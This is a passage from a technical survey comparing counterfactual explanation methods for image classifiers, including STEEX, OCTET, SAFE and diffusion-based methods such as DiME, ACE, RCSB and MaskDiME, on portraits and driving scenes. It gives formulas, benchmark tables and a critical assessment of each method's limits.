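Jacob and colleagues compared STEEX with Progressive Exaggeration and with DiVE, the method built on a variational autoencoder. In *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration* (2019), Singla, Pollack and colleagues train a generative adversarial network around the classifier they want to explain. The user asks for a change in the classifier's output, for example ten percentage points more "smiling", and the generator draws a face that should produce it. Repeating the request gives a series of portraits with wider and wider smiles.

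Training rewards the generator for producing realistic portraits, changing the classifier's output by the requested amount, and recovering the original face when the request is reversed. Because the second objective depends on the classifier's output, each new classifier needs a newly trained generator. STEEX avoids this retraining but has to run a search for every image.

STEEX flipped more than 99.5 per cent of decisions for all five classifiers tested, partly because λ was set to reach that rate on the training images. The table below gives the other scores. In cells with two numbers, the first is for the smile classifier and the second is for the "young" classifier.

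| Measure and dataset | Progressive Exaggeration | DiVE | STEEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID, CelebA | 35.8 / 53.4 | 29.4 / 33.8 | 10.2 / 11.8 |
| FID, CelebAMask-HQ | 52.4 / 60.7 | 107.0 / 107.5 | 21.9 / 26.8 |
| FID, BDD100K | 141.6 | – | 58.8 |
| Face verification accuracy (%), CelebA | 85.3 / 72.2 | 97.3 / 98.2 | 96.9 / 97.5 |
| Face verification accuracy (%), CelebAMask-HQ | 79.8 / 76.2 | 35.7 / 32.3 | 97.6 / 96.0 |
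| MNAC, CelebAMask-HQ | 7.71 / 8.51 | 7.41 / 6.76 | 5.27 / 5.63 |

DiVE has no score for BDD100K because it failed to train on that dataset. Jacob and colleagues used its official code, but nearly every image it rebuilt came out uniformly grey. Its poor scores on the sharper portraits also come mostly from its autoencoder rather than from the search for an explanation. When the autoencoder rebuilt those portraits without trying to change them, only 45.9 per cent still passed as the same person. Progressive Exaggeration produced street scenes, but they were blurred and had lost important details.

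The scores for the small CelebA portraits are less comparable than they look, because Jacob and colleagues copied the older methods' scores from the original papers. Progressive Exaggeration's FID of 35.8 covers portraits from the whole range of classifier outputs, including many mild edits. Singla and colleagues reported 46.9 and 56.3 for portraits at the two ends of that range, although FID also tends to be higher for smaller groups of images. STEEX's lead is large enough that this hardly matters. For the sharper portraits and the street scenes, Jacob and colleagues trained the older methods themselves, so those comparisons use the same protocol.

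STEEX as a whole works better than its predecessors on complex images, but it is unclear how much of the lead comes from the semantic constraint. STEEX also has a newer generator and, unlike the other two methods, learned from thousands of images with a hand-drawn label for every pixel. Jacob and colleagues credit the semantic layout for the low MNAC, but they didn't test a version of STEEX without it.

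Some later evidence favours designs made for scenes with many relevant objects. *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) introduced TIME, a general-purpose method that doesn't need access to the decision model's gradients. On BDD100K, TIME flipped only 81.8 per cent of decisions and changed most parts of the image. The paper concludes that such scenes need their own architectures. TIME's FID was 51.5, slightly better than STEEX's, so the problem would not have been visible from FID alone.

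### How much of the score comes from rebuilding the image

Before the search starts, STEEX has already replaced the query image with the generator's copy of it. Jacob and colleagues scored these copies separately, with no edit at all:

| Dataset | FID, copy only | FID, edited | MNAC, copy only | MNAC, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 8.4 | 10.2 / 11.8 | 2.04 | 4.11 / 3.44 |
| CelebAMask-HQ | 21.7 | 21.9 / 26.8 | 3.72 | 5.27 / 5.63 |
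| BDD100K | 56.3 | 58.8 | – | – |

On street scenes, the copies alone have an FID of 56.3, and the edits raise it only to 58.8. STEEX's poor FID next to the diffusion methods is therefore almost entirely due to its generator. That generator already had difficulty with streets in its original tests, where Zhu and colleagues reported an FID of 17.7 for portraits and 50.4 for Cityscapes, another dataset of street scenes.

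The MNAC figures give a better impression of the search than the headline scores do. On the sharper portraits, the oracle detects 3.72 changed attributes even in unedited copies. Smile edits add about 1.6 and age edits about 1.9. A perfect edit would add 1, for the target attribute. Part of the 3.72 may come from the oracle labelling slightly different versions of the same face inconsistently.

The copying also affects the decision model's output. Jacob and colleagues report its scores for ten portraits and their copies. Copying alone raised the probability of a smile from 0.19 to 0.41 in one portrait, most of the way to the 0.5 at which the decision flips, and the probability of "young" from 0.58 to 0.86 in another. None of the ten copies crossed 0.5. A careful user would compare the counterfactual image with the copy, since only the search causes the differences between them.

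In a few of the same portraits, an edit affected more than its target. In the portrait whose smile score had risen to 0.41, making the person look young lowered that score to 0.00.

To check whether errors in the inferred layout limit the method, Jacob and colleagues also replaced the segmentation network's output with the hand-drawn layouts of CelebAMask-HQ. For the smile classifier, the FID improved only from 21.9 to 21.2 and face verification accuracy from 97.6 to 98.9 per cent, so the inferred layouts are evidently good enough for faces. They didn't repeat the test on street scenes, where a distant traffic light may cover only a few dozen pixels and the segmentation network can miss it.

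### Three classifiers that saw different parts of a face

Nobody knows exactly what an ordinary classifier relies on, so it is difficult to check whether an explanation is right. To avoid this problem, Jacob and colleagues trained three "young" classifiers on portraits with most of the face blacked out, so that each could learn only from the part left visible. The researchers then produced counterfactuals for all three on complete portraits.

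The edited portraits differed as expected. STEEX mainly changed hair colour for the classifier trained on the top of the image. It changed wrinkles for the one trained on the middle, and facial hair and the neck for the one trained on the bottom.

They also measured how far each category's code moved on average over the validation set. The codes for different categories have different scales, so movements in the hair and nose codes can't be compared directly. They therefore divided each figure by the average for the same category across the classifiers to get its relative impact. If the hair code moved by 3 for one classifier and by 1.5 on average across the classifiers, its relative impact would be 2. The table gives the three categories with the highest and lowest relative impact, along with the accuracies from the supplement.

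| Visible part in training (image of 256×256 pixels) | Accuracy (%) | Highest impact | Lowest impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 65 rows | 83 | hat, hair, background | necklace, eyes, lips |
| Central rectangle, 110×60 | 87 | nose, glasses, eyes | necklace, neck, hat |
| Bottom 56 rows | 86 | neck, necklace, clothes | eyes, eyebrows, glasses |

A classifier trained on complete portraits reached 89 per cent accuracy. Each part of the face is therefore almost enough to predict age by itself, and accuracy would not show that the three classifiers rely on different features. The explanations do show this, which is the best evidence in the paper that STEEX reflects the particular model it explains and doesn't just draw a typical young or old face.

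The test has two weaknesses. First, the classifiers were trained only on images with the hidden areas blacked out, so they never learned to ignore real content there. When they receive a complete portrait, pixels outside their part of the face may affect them unpredictably, which makes the correct answer less certain than it seems. Second, the impact measure is relative. It shows that one classifier depends on hair more than the others do, but someone checking a single classifier has nothing to compare it with.

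Singla and colleagues had earlier planted a different kind of flaw by training a smile classifier on portraits in which everyone who smiled was a man. When their method edited faces towards "not smiling", a separate network detected a change of gender in 35 per cent of cases, against 8 per cent for a classifier trained on balanced data. For edits towards "smiling", the figures were 12 and 7 per cent. STEEX would have trouble showing such a flaw clearly because it has codes for hair, skin and lips but none for gender, so the viewer would have to infer the change of gender from changes in several regions.

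### What a fixed layout rules out

The most serious restriction is that STEEX can't change the layout of a scene. It can repaint a car but can't move it closer, remove it or put a pedestrian in front of it. If a model stops because the car ahead is too near, STEEX will still almost always return a counterfactual, but one that changes only colours and textures. The high flip rate may then mislead the user, who gets a plausible explanation about brake lights when the real reason was distance. Jacob and colleagues name moving, adding and removing objects as future work.

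The encoder also averages each category into one code. A red car and a white car therefore share a code that describes neither well, which probably contributes to the poor copies of street scenes. Editing the code changes every car at once, and because it covers a car's whole appearance, the paint may change along with the brake lights. Zemni and colleagues observed that STEEX tends to restyle a whole category when only one object matters to the decision. Zhu and colleagues note that the generator's encoder can instead produce a code for each object if the dataset labels objects individually.

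Those labels are expensive, and even the simpler category labels exist for only a tenth of BDD100K. A user who wants to explain a model for warehouses or medical scans would first need thousands of images with a category for every pixel. Even then, the user could target only regions that have their own label.

Finally, errors in the generator's reconstruction of the image appear everywhere, including in regions the user wanted to leave alone. When an edit targets the traffic lights, the buildings may also change slightly, which Jacob and colleagues attribute mostly to these errors.

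Later methods removed several of these restrictions. OCTET, by Zemni and colleagues, has a separate code for each object, can move objects and needs no segmentation labels. But it lacks category names, so the user has to find out which code belongs to which car. Sobieski and colleagues let the user paint a region with a brush or describe it in words, and their method leaves all pixels outside that region unchanged. Guo and colleagues use the decision model's gradients to select the region, so their method needs no labels either. *Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Compositional Generative Models* combines a diffusion model with codes for individual objects, so an edit can target one object or a part of it.

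## Moving, adding and removing objects in a driving scene

Zemni and colleagues designed OCTET to answer questions that STEEX cannot, such as whether a model stopped because the car ahead was too close. The objective is again a decision loss plus a weighted distance between codes. The main difference is the generator, which represents a street as a collection of objects that can move, appear or disappear.

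### A street made of blobs

The generator is adapted from a network that Epstein, Park and colleagues (2022) trained on photographs of rooms and described in *BlobGAN*. Its layout network turns random noise into a list of soft-edged ellipses, called blobs, and a second network draws a picture from them. For streets, Zemni and colleagues use 40 blobs.

Each blob has five spatial numbers: two for the position of its centre and one each for size, aspect ratio and rotation. The layout of a whole street, with 40 blobs, therefore takes 200 numbers. Each blob also has a style vector that describes how its object looks.

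To place a blob, the network computes its opacity at every point of a grid:

opacity = sigmoid(s − d)

Here s is the blob's size and d is the squared distance from its centre, scaled to the shape of the ellipse. The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With s = 3, the opacity is 0.95 at the centre and falls to 0.5 where d = 3. With s = −5, the opacity is below 0.01 everywhere, so the object disappears. Zemni and colleagues treat a blob as absent whenever its size is zero or negative, so they can add or remove an object by changing only its size.

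Blobs later in the list hide earlier ones where they overlap. If a car has an opacity of 0.9 at some point and a later blob has an opacity of 0.8 there, the car's weight at that point is 0.9 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.18. The network mixes the style vectors by these weights at each grid point, and convolutional layers turn the result into an image.

The network is trained only to fool a discriminator, without labels for the number, class or position of objects. Epstein and colleagues explain why blobs still come to match objects. Everything inside a blob shares the same features, which suits an area of similar appearance, and convolutional layers work locally, so a blob mainly affects the picture around it. The researchers also shifted, resized and rotated the blobs slightly at random during training, which discourages solutions where several blobs must line up exactly to form one object. In their bedroom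 model, deleting the bed's blob produced a bedroom without a bed, although such rooms are extremely rare in the training photographs.

### Finding the blobs of a real photograph

An explanation starts from a photograph, so OCTET first has to find blobs that reproduce it. This step, called inversion, takes 85 per cent of the roughly 28 seconds OCTET needs per image.

An encoder network makes a first guess. It trains on generated pictures, whose codes are known, and then on real photographs as well. The guess captures the rough structure and colours of the scene, but only 71.5 per cent of the resulting copies get the same decision as the original. An optimiser then refines the blobs of each photograph by minimising the sum of four terms:

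- the LPIPS distance between the copy and the photograph
- the pixel-by-pixel difference between them
- the difference between the decision model's internal features for the two images
- the distance between the refined blobs and the encoder's guess

Zemni and colleagues left out one term at a time to see what each contributes:

| Refinement | FID | LPIPS | Same decision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four terms | 53.3 | 0.423 | 91.3 |
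| Without LPIPS | 50.2 | 0.562 | 92.8 |
| Without pixel difference | 57.0 | 0.427 | 91.4 |
| Without decision model's features | 54.4 | 0.415 | 73.0 |
| Without encoder's guess | 52.0 | 0.418 | 91.3 |

The third term matters most for an explanation. Without it, more than a quarter of the copies get a different decision. The last term doesn't seem to improve the three scores, but without it some objects disappeared from the copies, especially grey cars that blend into the road. None of the scores reflected the loss of a car, which is worrying for a driving application.

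Even with all four terms, 8.7 per cent of the copies get a different decision before the search begins. If the decision is yes or no, the different answer is already the target, so these copies would count as successful flips even though the search changed nothing, unless the evaluation excludes them.

The third term also makes the inversion specific to one decision model. Explaining a new model means inverting every photograph again, and the encoder's training uses the same features. The generator can be reused, and this saves the most time because training it took 17 days on one high-end graphics processor.

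### Why the search adds up absolute differences

Once it has the blobs of the query image, OCTET looks for new ones:

minimise over φ, ψ: decision loss + λ · Σ_k ( ‖φ_k − φ_k(query)‖₁ + ‖ψ_k − ψ_k(query)‖₁ )

The five spatial numbers of blob k are φ_k, and its style vector is ψ_k. The symbol ‖·‖₁ is the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences. STEEX's squared L2 distance, the sum of the squared differences, tends to spread an edit over several codes, as in the example of the traffic light and the car.

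Suppose the decision model's score must rise by 2, and that it rises by 3, 1 and 1 for each unit of change in three codes. The cheapest solutions under the two distances are:

| Distance to minimise | Change in the three codes | Sum of squares | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared L2 | 0.55, 0.18, 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| L1 | 0.67, 0, 0 | 0.44 | 0.67 |

Both raise the score by 2. They differ because the two distances penalise a small first step differently. The squared distance gives a change of c a penalty of c², so a first step of 0.01 adds only 0.0001, and it is worth moving every code that affects the score. Under L1 the same step adds 0.01, as does each further step, so the penalty is lowest when the whole rise comes from the code with the greatest effect per unit.

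The L1 distance keeps the number of changed values small, but not necessarily the number of changed objects. A style vector holds hundreds of numbers, and changing two of them in one blob adds as much to the distance as changing one in each of two blobs. A penalty on each blob's overall change, without squaring, would favour edits to few objects more directly.

It is also unclear how much L1 helps in practice, because the published ablations test the inversion but not the distance term. When Zemni and colleagues started from generated pictures, which need no inversion, the edits were visibly sparse, which is some evidence that the search makes few changes. With real photographs, most of the unwanted changes come from the inversion.

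### Results for four driving actions

Zemni and colleagues tested OCTET on a classifier for the four BDD-OIA actions. They compared it with the released version of STEEX and with a style-only OCTET, in which the blobs keep their positions and sizes. Like STEEX, the style-only version can't move anything, so it is a closer match to STEEX than the full OCTET is.

They repeated the search with different values of λ and plotted FID against LPIPS. Both versions of OCTET had a lower FID than STEEX, and the style-only version also stayed closer to the query image on LPIPS. The LPIPS of full OCTET varied widely with λ, because this measure penalises moved objects heavily. The chart gives a flip rate for every point. Read in the order of its legend, the lowest and highest rates across the values of λ are:

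| Flip rate (%) | OCTET | OCTET, style only | STEEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move forward | 93.6–100 | 90.3–100 | 92.9–100 |
| Stop | 87.0–99.2 | 85.9–98.9 | 91.8–99.9 |
| Turn left | 80.1–99.7 | 81.2–99.0 | 85.1–100 |
| Turn right | 85.3–99.9 | 80.1–99.5 | 44.1–100 |

With a small enough λ, all three methods flip nearly every decision. The low ends aren't comparable, because the same λ penalises different codes in each method.

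OCTET probably has a better FID than STEEX mostly because its unedited copies of the images are better. On 1,000 validation images, these copies had an FID of 53.3 for OCTET and 60.2 for STEEX, even though STEEX received correct segmentation maps for this test. All the edited images in the chart have an FID between about 54 and 62, so the search itself can have added little to the FID.

The comparison between style-only OCTET and STEEX has a similar weakness. Zemni and colleagues attribute OCTET's lower LPIPS to its use of a separate code for each object. That is plausible, but the two methods also use different generators and distance terms.

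The example images are stronger evidence for OCTET. For "move forward" and "stop", full OCTET changed the distance to the car in front, while the style-only version changed that car's brake lights. The classifier apparently uses both, but a method with a fixed layout can only find the brake lights. In another scene, OCTET moved the cars parked on the left closer, and the classifier no longer predicted that the car could go left.

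### Asking about one object

As with STEEX, the user can restrict the search, but here they can limit it to a single object, or to that object's position or style alone. In the scene with the parked cars, moving one yellow car to the left was enough to flip the decision. Changing only the road, where a double line appeared, also flipped it.

In a second scene, the car in front seemed to have its brake lights on, yet the model didn't choose "stop". Zemni and colleagues let the search change only that car. The decision became "stop" when the car was closer and its brake light stood out more. Because both changed together, it is unclear whether the shorter distance alone would have been enough. Rerunning the search on only the spatial numbers would test this.

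They then let the search add cars to the picture by switching on car blobs that had been absent. The model also output "stop" when another vehicle appeared with its brake lights on. They call this unexpected and suggest investigating the model further. It may be a flaw if the model reacts to brake lights in irrelevant lanes, but one scene isn't enough to show how common the behaviour is.

Zemni and colleagues identified which object each blob produces by switching off each blob in 200 generated pictures and using a segmentation network to count how many pixels of each category disappeared. Six of the 40 blobs were very likely to be cars. They also plotted each blob's centre in 10,000 generated scenes and found that blob 30 is usually a car in the middle and blob 35 a car on the right. Naming the blobs therefore still requires a network trained with segmentation labels.

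### Explaining a model that marks drivable road

Besides models that choose an action, Zemni and colleagues applied OCTET to a network that divides the road into the car's own lane, other drivable lanes and background. They replaced the decision loss with a segmentation loss, which compares the network's output with a target map pixel by pixel. The user draws the target map, for example by deleting a side lane from the original output, and OCTET searches for a street scene that would lead the network to output that map.

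The edits changed road markings and the positions of vehicles. They suggest that the network treats a lane beyond broken white lines as drivable but not one beyond a double yellow line, particularly if the lane is also hatched. When a car was in a drivable lane, the network could mark only the occupied part as undrivable. This part of the evaluation consists of selected pictures, with no flip rate or equivalent score.

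### Letting a saliency map choose where to edit

Samadi, Shirian and colleagues (2023) object that STEEX and OCTET search among features the user has selected, so they may miss a smaller change elsewhere. Their method, SAFE, uses a saliency map to decide where to edit. The criticism is fair for targeted edits, but both older methods can also search all their codes at once, in which case the limit is what the generator can represent.

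SAFE trains a generator that takes an image, its saliency map and a target decision, and produces the edited image in one pass. The saliency map comes from Grad-CAM, which uses the decision model's gradients to mark influential regions. The generator outputs new colours along with a mask that says where to apply them. During training it also has to turn each edited image back into the original, which discourages needless changes. The new part is a penalty on edits in places with low saliency:

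penalty = ‖(x − x′) ⊙ (1 − s)‖₁

Here x is the query image, x′ is the edited image, s is the saliency map with values from 0 to 1, and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Changing a pixel by 0.5 adds 0.05 to the penalty where the saliency is 0.9, and 0.45 where it is 0.1.

Samadi and colleagues tested two weights for this penalty on BDD100K against two general image-translation networks, which they had trained with the decision model's outputs as labels:

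| Method | FID | LPIPS | Sparsity (lower is better) | Flip rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarGAN | 19.3 | 0.117 | 0.999 | 56.4 |
| AttentionGAN | 28.9 | 0.196 | 0.574 | 55.1 |
| SAFE, weight 1 | 28.5 | 0.204 | 0.413 | 93.8 |
| SAFE, weight 5 | 29.2 | 0.225 | 0.409 | 91.4 |

SAFE builds on AttentionGAN, so the rise in flip rate from 55 to 94 per cent is good evidence that the added saliency information helps. The effect of the weight is less clear. Samadi and colleagues write that a higher weight keeps the edited image closer to the original, but they report a higher LPIPS and a larger average change per pixel.

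They also report that SAFE has about half the FID and LPIPS of OCTET (28.5 against 55.0, and 0.204 against 0.422) and a slightly lower flip rate (93.8 against 96.1 per cent). This comparison doesn't show that SAFE gives better explanations, because they took the OCTET figures from the earlier work without rerunning the method, and they used images of half the width and height and a different decision model. SAFE can also keep the original pixels wherever its mask is closed, while OCTET has to regenerate the whole image.

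In one of SAFE's examples, the decision changed from "stop" to "go" after the car in front faded away. In another, a pedestrian and a yellow vehicle faded and a street sign turned into a green traffic light. Samadi and colleagues conclude that the decision model has learned to focus on relevant features. The second example doesn't support this well, because it makes three changes at once and the user can't ask for just one of them. The generator also learns to produce images typical of the target decision, so it may add a green light because scenes labelled "go" often contain one, even if fading the pedestrian had already flipped the decision.

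Using saliency to choose the region also brings back the doubts about saliency maps that motivated counterfactuals. If Grad-CAM overlooks a region that matters, the penalty discourages edits there. The diffusion methods in the next section also require choosing where to allow changes.

### The limits of blob scenes

The most obvious limit is image quality. Even unedited copies had an FID above 50, far worse than the 1.0 to 7.9 that the diffusion methods and MaskDiME reached on the same dataset, although those methods start from the photograph and leave much of it nearly intact. OCTET kept lane markings and brake lights that STEEX sometimes lost, but STEEX sometimes reproduced small background details, such as the shape of trees, more accurately.

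Blobs also match objects only loosely. BDD-OIA scenes are crowded by design, but Zemni and colleagues identified six likely car blobs. In such scenes, several cars may have to share a blob, and a distant pedestrian may not have one. Moving a blob would then move more than one object, or part of one.

The scenes have no real geometry either. Bringing a car closer means enlarging its ellipse and moving it down the picture, but the distance term doesn't require the two changes to agree. The order of the list also fixes which blobs hide others, so a car that moves closer can't automatically pass in front of a blob later in the list.

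Unusual scenes are probably the hardest. Epstein and colleagues found that their bedroom model produced more realistic images than StyleGAN2, a leading generator of the time, but covered slightly less of the variety in the data (a recall of 0.446 against 0.449). They suggest the model may leave out odd arrangements that blobs can't represent. The difference is tiny for bedrooms, but people would most want to inspect a driving model on scenes like an overturned lorry or a person lying in the road.

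### Editing by instruction, without a search

Newer image editors avoid many of these problems. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) describes diffusion models as the standard that followed GANs and variational autoencoders. Several driving studies from 2026 change objects with general-purpose editors that don't need blobs, inversion or training on street scenes.

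For *SparseWAM*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used FLUX.2, an image editor that follows written instructions, to remove the car ahead from 400 photographs, add a pedestrian to 400 others, and change scenes to night or rain. Two annotators checked whether each edit was complete, left the road unchanged and avoided visible artefacts, and they rejected only 1.82 per cent of the first attempts. The scenes were fairly easy, all in daylight with either a car 5 to 30 metres ahead or an open road. Even so, blob editing has no comparable record of successful edits.

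Unlike OCTET, the study by Yang and colleagues used its edits to measure how far each one shifted a network's internal representation of the scene. The representation from DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network, was more sensitive to night and rain than to the changed objects (0.69 against 0.30), while their own compact representation was more sensitive to the objects (0.74 against 0.52). These figures don't show whether any driving decision flipped.

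Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) examined the output of a planner, a network that predicts the car's path for the next five seconds. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, an object detector lists what is in the picture, a vision-language model writes an editing instruction, and an image editor carries it out. Turning a green light red changed the planned path from driving on to a full stop, and adding a stop sign shortened the path. The researchers acknowledge that imperfect edits may distort the results.

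Their planner also receives the car's recent motion and intended route. When they varied the inputs separately, the image alone explained 14.3 per cent of the variation in the planner's internal features, and its interactions with the other inputs explained a further 18.5 per cent. Editing only the image therefore leaves out much of what determines the path such a planner chooses. OCTET didn't face this problem because the classifiers it explained took a single image as their only input.

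In this recent work, text-instructed editors now generate the changed scene, but they don't search for which change to make. Yang and colleagues chose their edits in advance, Gagvani and colleagues had a language model propose them, and Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *What Do They See?*, erased each detected object in turn to test a driving model that reasons in language. Such tests can confirm a suspicion about pedestrians or traffic lights, but they don't look for the smallest change that flips a decision. Adding or removing an object also can't show how close the car ahead must be before the model stops. OCTET can show this because its optimiser uses the decision model's gradients to adjust objects' positions and sizes continuously. The compositional diffusion method from the end of the previous section also keeps a code for each object, so it may be a more direct successor to OCTET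 than the instruction-based editors.

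## Confining diffusion edits to the regions that matter

OCTET has to redraw the whole street from its blobs, whereas diffusion methods start from the photograph with some noise added. Most newer diffusion methods also copy the original pixels back outside a chosen region. This gives much better pictures but requires a way to choose which pixels may change.

### Guiding a diffusion model with a classifier

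To edit a query image x, a diffusion method first adds random noise:

z_t = √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · ε

Here ε is the noise, and α_t falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as the step number t rises. With α_t = 0.64, the noisy image z_t is 0.8 times the photograph plus 0.6 times the noise. Pure noise would contain nothing of the original scene, so DiME, the first counterfactual method to use diffusion, stops adding noise after 60 of 200 steps.

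The network then removes the noise step by step. At each step it predicts a mean μ and a variance Σ for the slightly cleaner image, and the method draws the next image from that distribution. Without further intervention this produces a picture much like the query. Classifier guidance shifts the mean before each draw:

guided mean = μ − Σ · g

where g is the gradient of the loss, which combines the decision loss with a penalty for departing from the query. Suppose the network predicts a mean of 0.50 and a variance of 0.01 for one pixel, and the gradient there is −3, so that raising the pixel lowers the loss. The guided mean is 0.50 + 0.01 × 3 = 0.53. The network keeps denoising after each shift, so meaningless patterns tend to disappear, while a shift towards a smile can grow into one.

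The gradient has to come from the decision model, but z_t is noisy and ordinary classifiers are trained only on clean photographs. The original form of guidance used a classifier trained on noisy images. That doesn't work for explanations, since the result would explain the new classifier instead of the decision model.

In DiME, Jeanneret and colleagues run the diffusion model to the end at every step, without guidance, to get a clean picture for the decision model. Backpropagating through the denoising steps would take too much memory, so they rearrange the noise formula to find that a change of one unit in z_t corresponds to a change of 1/√α_t in the clean picture. They then multiply the gradient at the clean picture by this factor to approximate the gradient for the noisy one.

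They tested this on a small set of portraits:

| Source of the gradient | Flip rate (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 8.6 | 53.2 |
| Noisy image | 19.7 | 50.5 |
| Original query at every step | 70.0 | 98.9 |
| Freshly denoised image (DiME) | 97.9 | 50.2 |

The decision model gives almost no useful direction on noisy images. In the first row, 8.6 per cent of decisions flipped when the method only added noise and removed it again. A few of the flips reported for diffusion methods may therefore come from the generator rather than the search.

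DiME is slow because each of its 60 guided steps requires a clean picture, which takes up to 59 further steps to generate, for a total of about 1,800 network passes per explanation. It also does not restrict where the image may change, and Jeanneret and colleagues found that pendants and hands changed shape.

FastDiME, which Weng and colleagues published in 2024, replaces the repeated denoising with a single estimate. It subtracts the network's predicted noise from z_t and rescales the result. This gives roughly the average of all the clean images that could have produced z_t, so the estimate is often blurred. When Guo and colleagues used this estimate in DiME without other changes, the flip rate for smiles fell from 97.2 to 55.2 per cent and FID rose from 3.2 to 95.8. Fast methods therefore need stronger guidance, with some limit on where in the image it acts.

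### ACE: an attack through the denoiser

ACE runs an adversarial attack on the pixels but puts the diffusion model between the attacked image and the decision model. Jeanneret and colleagues write the search as

minimise over x′: decision loss(M(F(x′)), y) + λ · distance(x, x′)

The filter F adds a little noise to x′ and removes it again. Faint adversarial patterns should mostly disappear in the filter, so they no longer lower the loss, while a wider smile gets through. One round of the attack has four steps:

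1. Add noise to the current image x′ and denoise it.
2. Give the filtered image to the decision model and compute the loss.
3. Backpropagate the loss through the decision model and every denoising step to the pixels of x′.
4. Move each pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that lowers the loss.

ACE repeats this 50 times. Attacks that also use the size of the gradient worked as well but needed twice as many rounds.

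Unlike DiME, ACE computes the full gradient through the denoiser, which is only practical with a few denoising steps. It uses five on every dataset, from schedules of 25 steps for CelebA-HQ, 50 for CelebA and 100 for street scenes. An explanation takes about 500 network passes, compared with DiME's 1,800.

The attacked image, which Jeanneret and colleagues call a pre-explanation, can still contain artefacts and small changes anywhere. The second stage removes them. It measures how much each pixel has changed, widens the areas of large change slightly and applies a threshold, which gives a mask with the value 1 where edits may stay and 0 elsewhere. ACE then adds noise to the pre-explanation and denoises it again, and before each denoising step it builds a composite:

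composite = mask · noisy edit + (1 − mask) · query with the same amount of noise

Because both parts have the same noise level, the network can process the composite as one picture and blend the edges. No noise is left at the end, so every pixel outside the mask is identical to the query. The technique comes from RePaint, a method for filling in missing parts of photographs.

The ablation for smiles on CelebA shows what each part contributes. CD is the correlation difference, for which lower is better.

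| Version | FID | Split FID | MNAC | CD | Flip rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-explanation | 1.9 | 4.6 | 3.48 | 3.05 | 99.8 |
| Denoised again without a mask | 8.3 | 10.3 | 3.43 | 1.68 | 100.0 |
| Denoised again with the mask (ACE) | 1.3 | 4.0 | 2.94 | 1.73 | 99.9 |

Denoising again brings the attribute changes closer to the correlations in the data. It also alters the hair and background, but a mask prevents most of these unwanted changes.

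Jeanneret and colleagues also tested some explanations in the real world. Many edits from "young" to "old" added a frown, so they photographed one person with and without a frown, and the classifier's output changed as predicted. This test needs no generator, so it is better evidence than any score in the table, though it covers only one person.

ACE's mask depends on how much each pixel changed, which may have little to do with how much that pixel affected the classification. Luu, Le and colleagues (2025) object in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* that the diffusion model may alter an irrelevant area more than the one that decides the class. ACE would then keep the irrelevant change and could discard the important one.

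The filter may also let adversarial patterns through. Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, tested several methods on synthetic pictures that a classifier sorts by the brightness of a small square. They counted a flip only if the prediction of a second network, trained from scratch to reproduce the classifier's outputs, also changed. DiME succeeded in 6.0 per cent of cases, FastDiME in 6.5 per cent and ACE in none. The smooth counterfactual explorer, which Bender helped develop, reached 36 per cent. These pictures are much plainer than photographs, and the testers had a competing method. But ACE's filter used the smallest part of its noise schedule on street scenes, so it is harder to rule out that the coloured marks ACE adds to buildings are partly adversarial.

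### Choosing the region first

RCSB, by Sobieski and colleagues, fixes the region to edit before the search starts. Its generator is an image-to-image Schrödinger bridge, a model related to diffusion models and trained on pairs of images, one complete and one with a part missing. Generation starts from a photograph with noise only in the chosen region, so the rest of the image given to the decision model is always clean.

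The noise inside the region still disturbs the gradients, and Sobieski and colleagues make four corrections:

- They compute the gradient on a one-step estimate of the clean picture, as FastDiME does.
- They smooth the gradients across steps with the update rule of the Adam optimiser.
- They divide every gradient by the length of the first one, which keeps the step size under control.
- They start from a partly noised version of the region's original content, so some of its structure survives.

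The objective has no distance term, so the size of the region and the amount of initial noise determine how close the result stays to the query.

RCSB can select a region itself or accept one that the user draws or names. To select a region, it uses integrated gradients, a saliency method that adds up the decision model's gradients along a path of images leading to the photograph. The most influential pixels are usually scattered, so RCSB sums the saliency values within square cells and keeps the highest-scoring cells. A 256×256 image has 4,096 cells of 4×4 pixels, and a limit of 10 per cent keeps about 410 of them. In an example with larger cells, the selected region covered only a squirrel's head.

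Sobieski and colleagues tested RCSB on pairs of similar animals from ImageNet, a collection of about a million labelled photographs. This is harder than portraits because the whole animal may have to change. The table gives FID, with the flip rate in brackets, and includes two later methods:

| Method | Zebra and sorrel horse | Cheetah and cougar | Egyptian and Persian cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 222.9 (0.0%) | 268.2 (0.0%) | 322.8 (0.0%) |
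| ACE, absolute distance | 84.5 (47.0%) | 70.2 (77.0%) | 93.6 (85.0%) |
| RCSB | 8.0 (94.7%) | 17.2 (100%) | 23.0 (100%) |
| MaskDiME | 32.5 (99.7%) | 37.4 (100%) | 36.2 (100%) |
| CLEAR | 24.3 (99.9%) | 21.6 (100%) | 26.7 (100%) |

Much of RCSB's realism comes from the bridge. When Sobieski and colleagues kept the automatic regions and the guidance but replaced the bridge with each of three ordinary diffusion inpainters, at least 96 per cent of decisions still flipped, but FID on the zebra task rose to between 42.5 and 63.8.

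The RCSB paper also argues against using general-purpose generators such as Stable Diffusion, which was trained on about five billion images. Such a generator can add things that were not in the classifier's one million training images, and the classifier's reaction to them is weak evidence of how it usually makes decisions. RCSB therefore uses a generator trained on the same data as the classifier. The argument is weaker for driving, where people may want to know how a model reacts to unfamiliar things.

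### Updating the mask during the edit

Guo and colleagues object that a fixed region suits some edits poorly. For example, a smile begins at the mouth but also changes the cheeks and eyes as it forms. Their method, MaskDiME (February 2026), works like DiME but uses the one-step estimate and computes a new region at every step.

The region comes directly from the gradient of the decision loss. MaskDiME averages the gradient's absolute value over the three colour channels and keeps the top 5 per cent of pixels for smiles, or 10 per cent for age and all other tasks. It then uses two masks:

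- The wider mask applies to the noisy image. Outside it, MaskDiME restores the query with a matching amount of noise.
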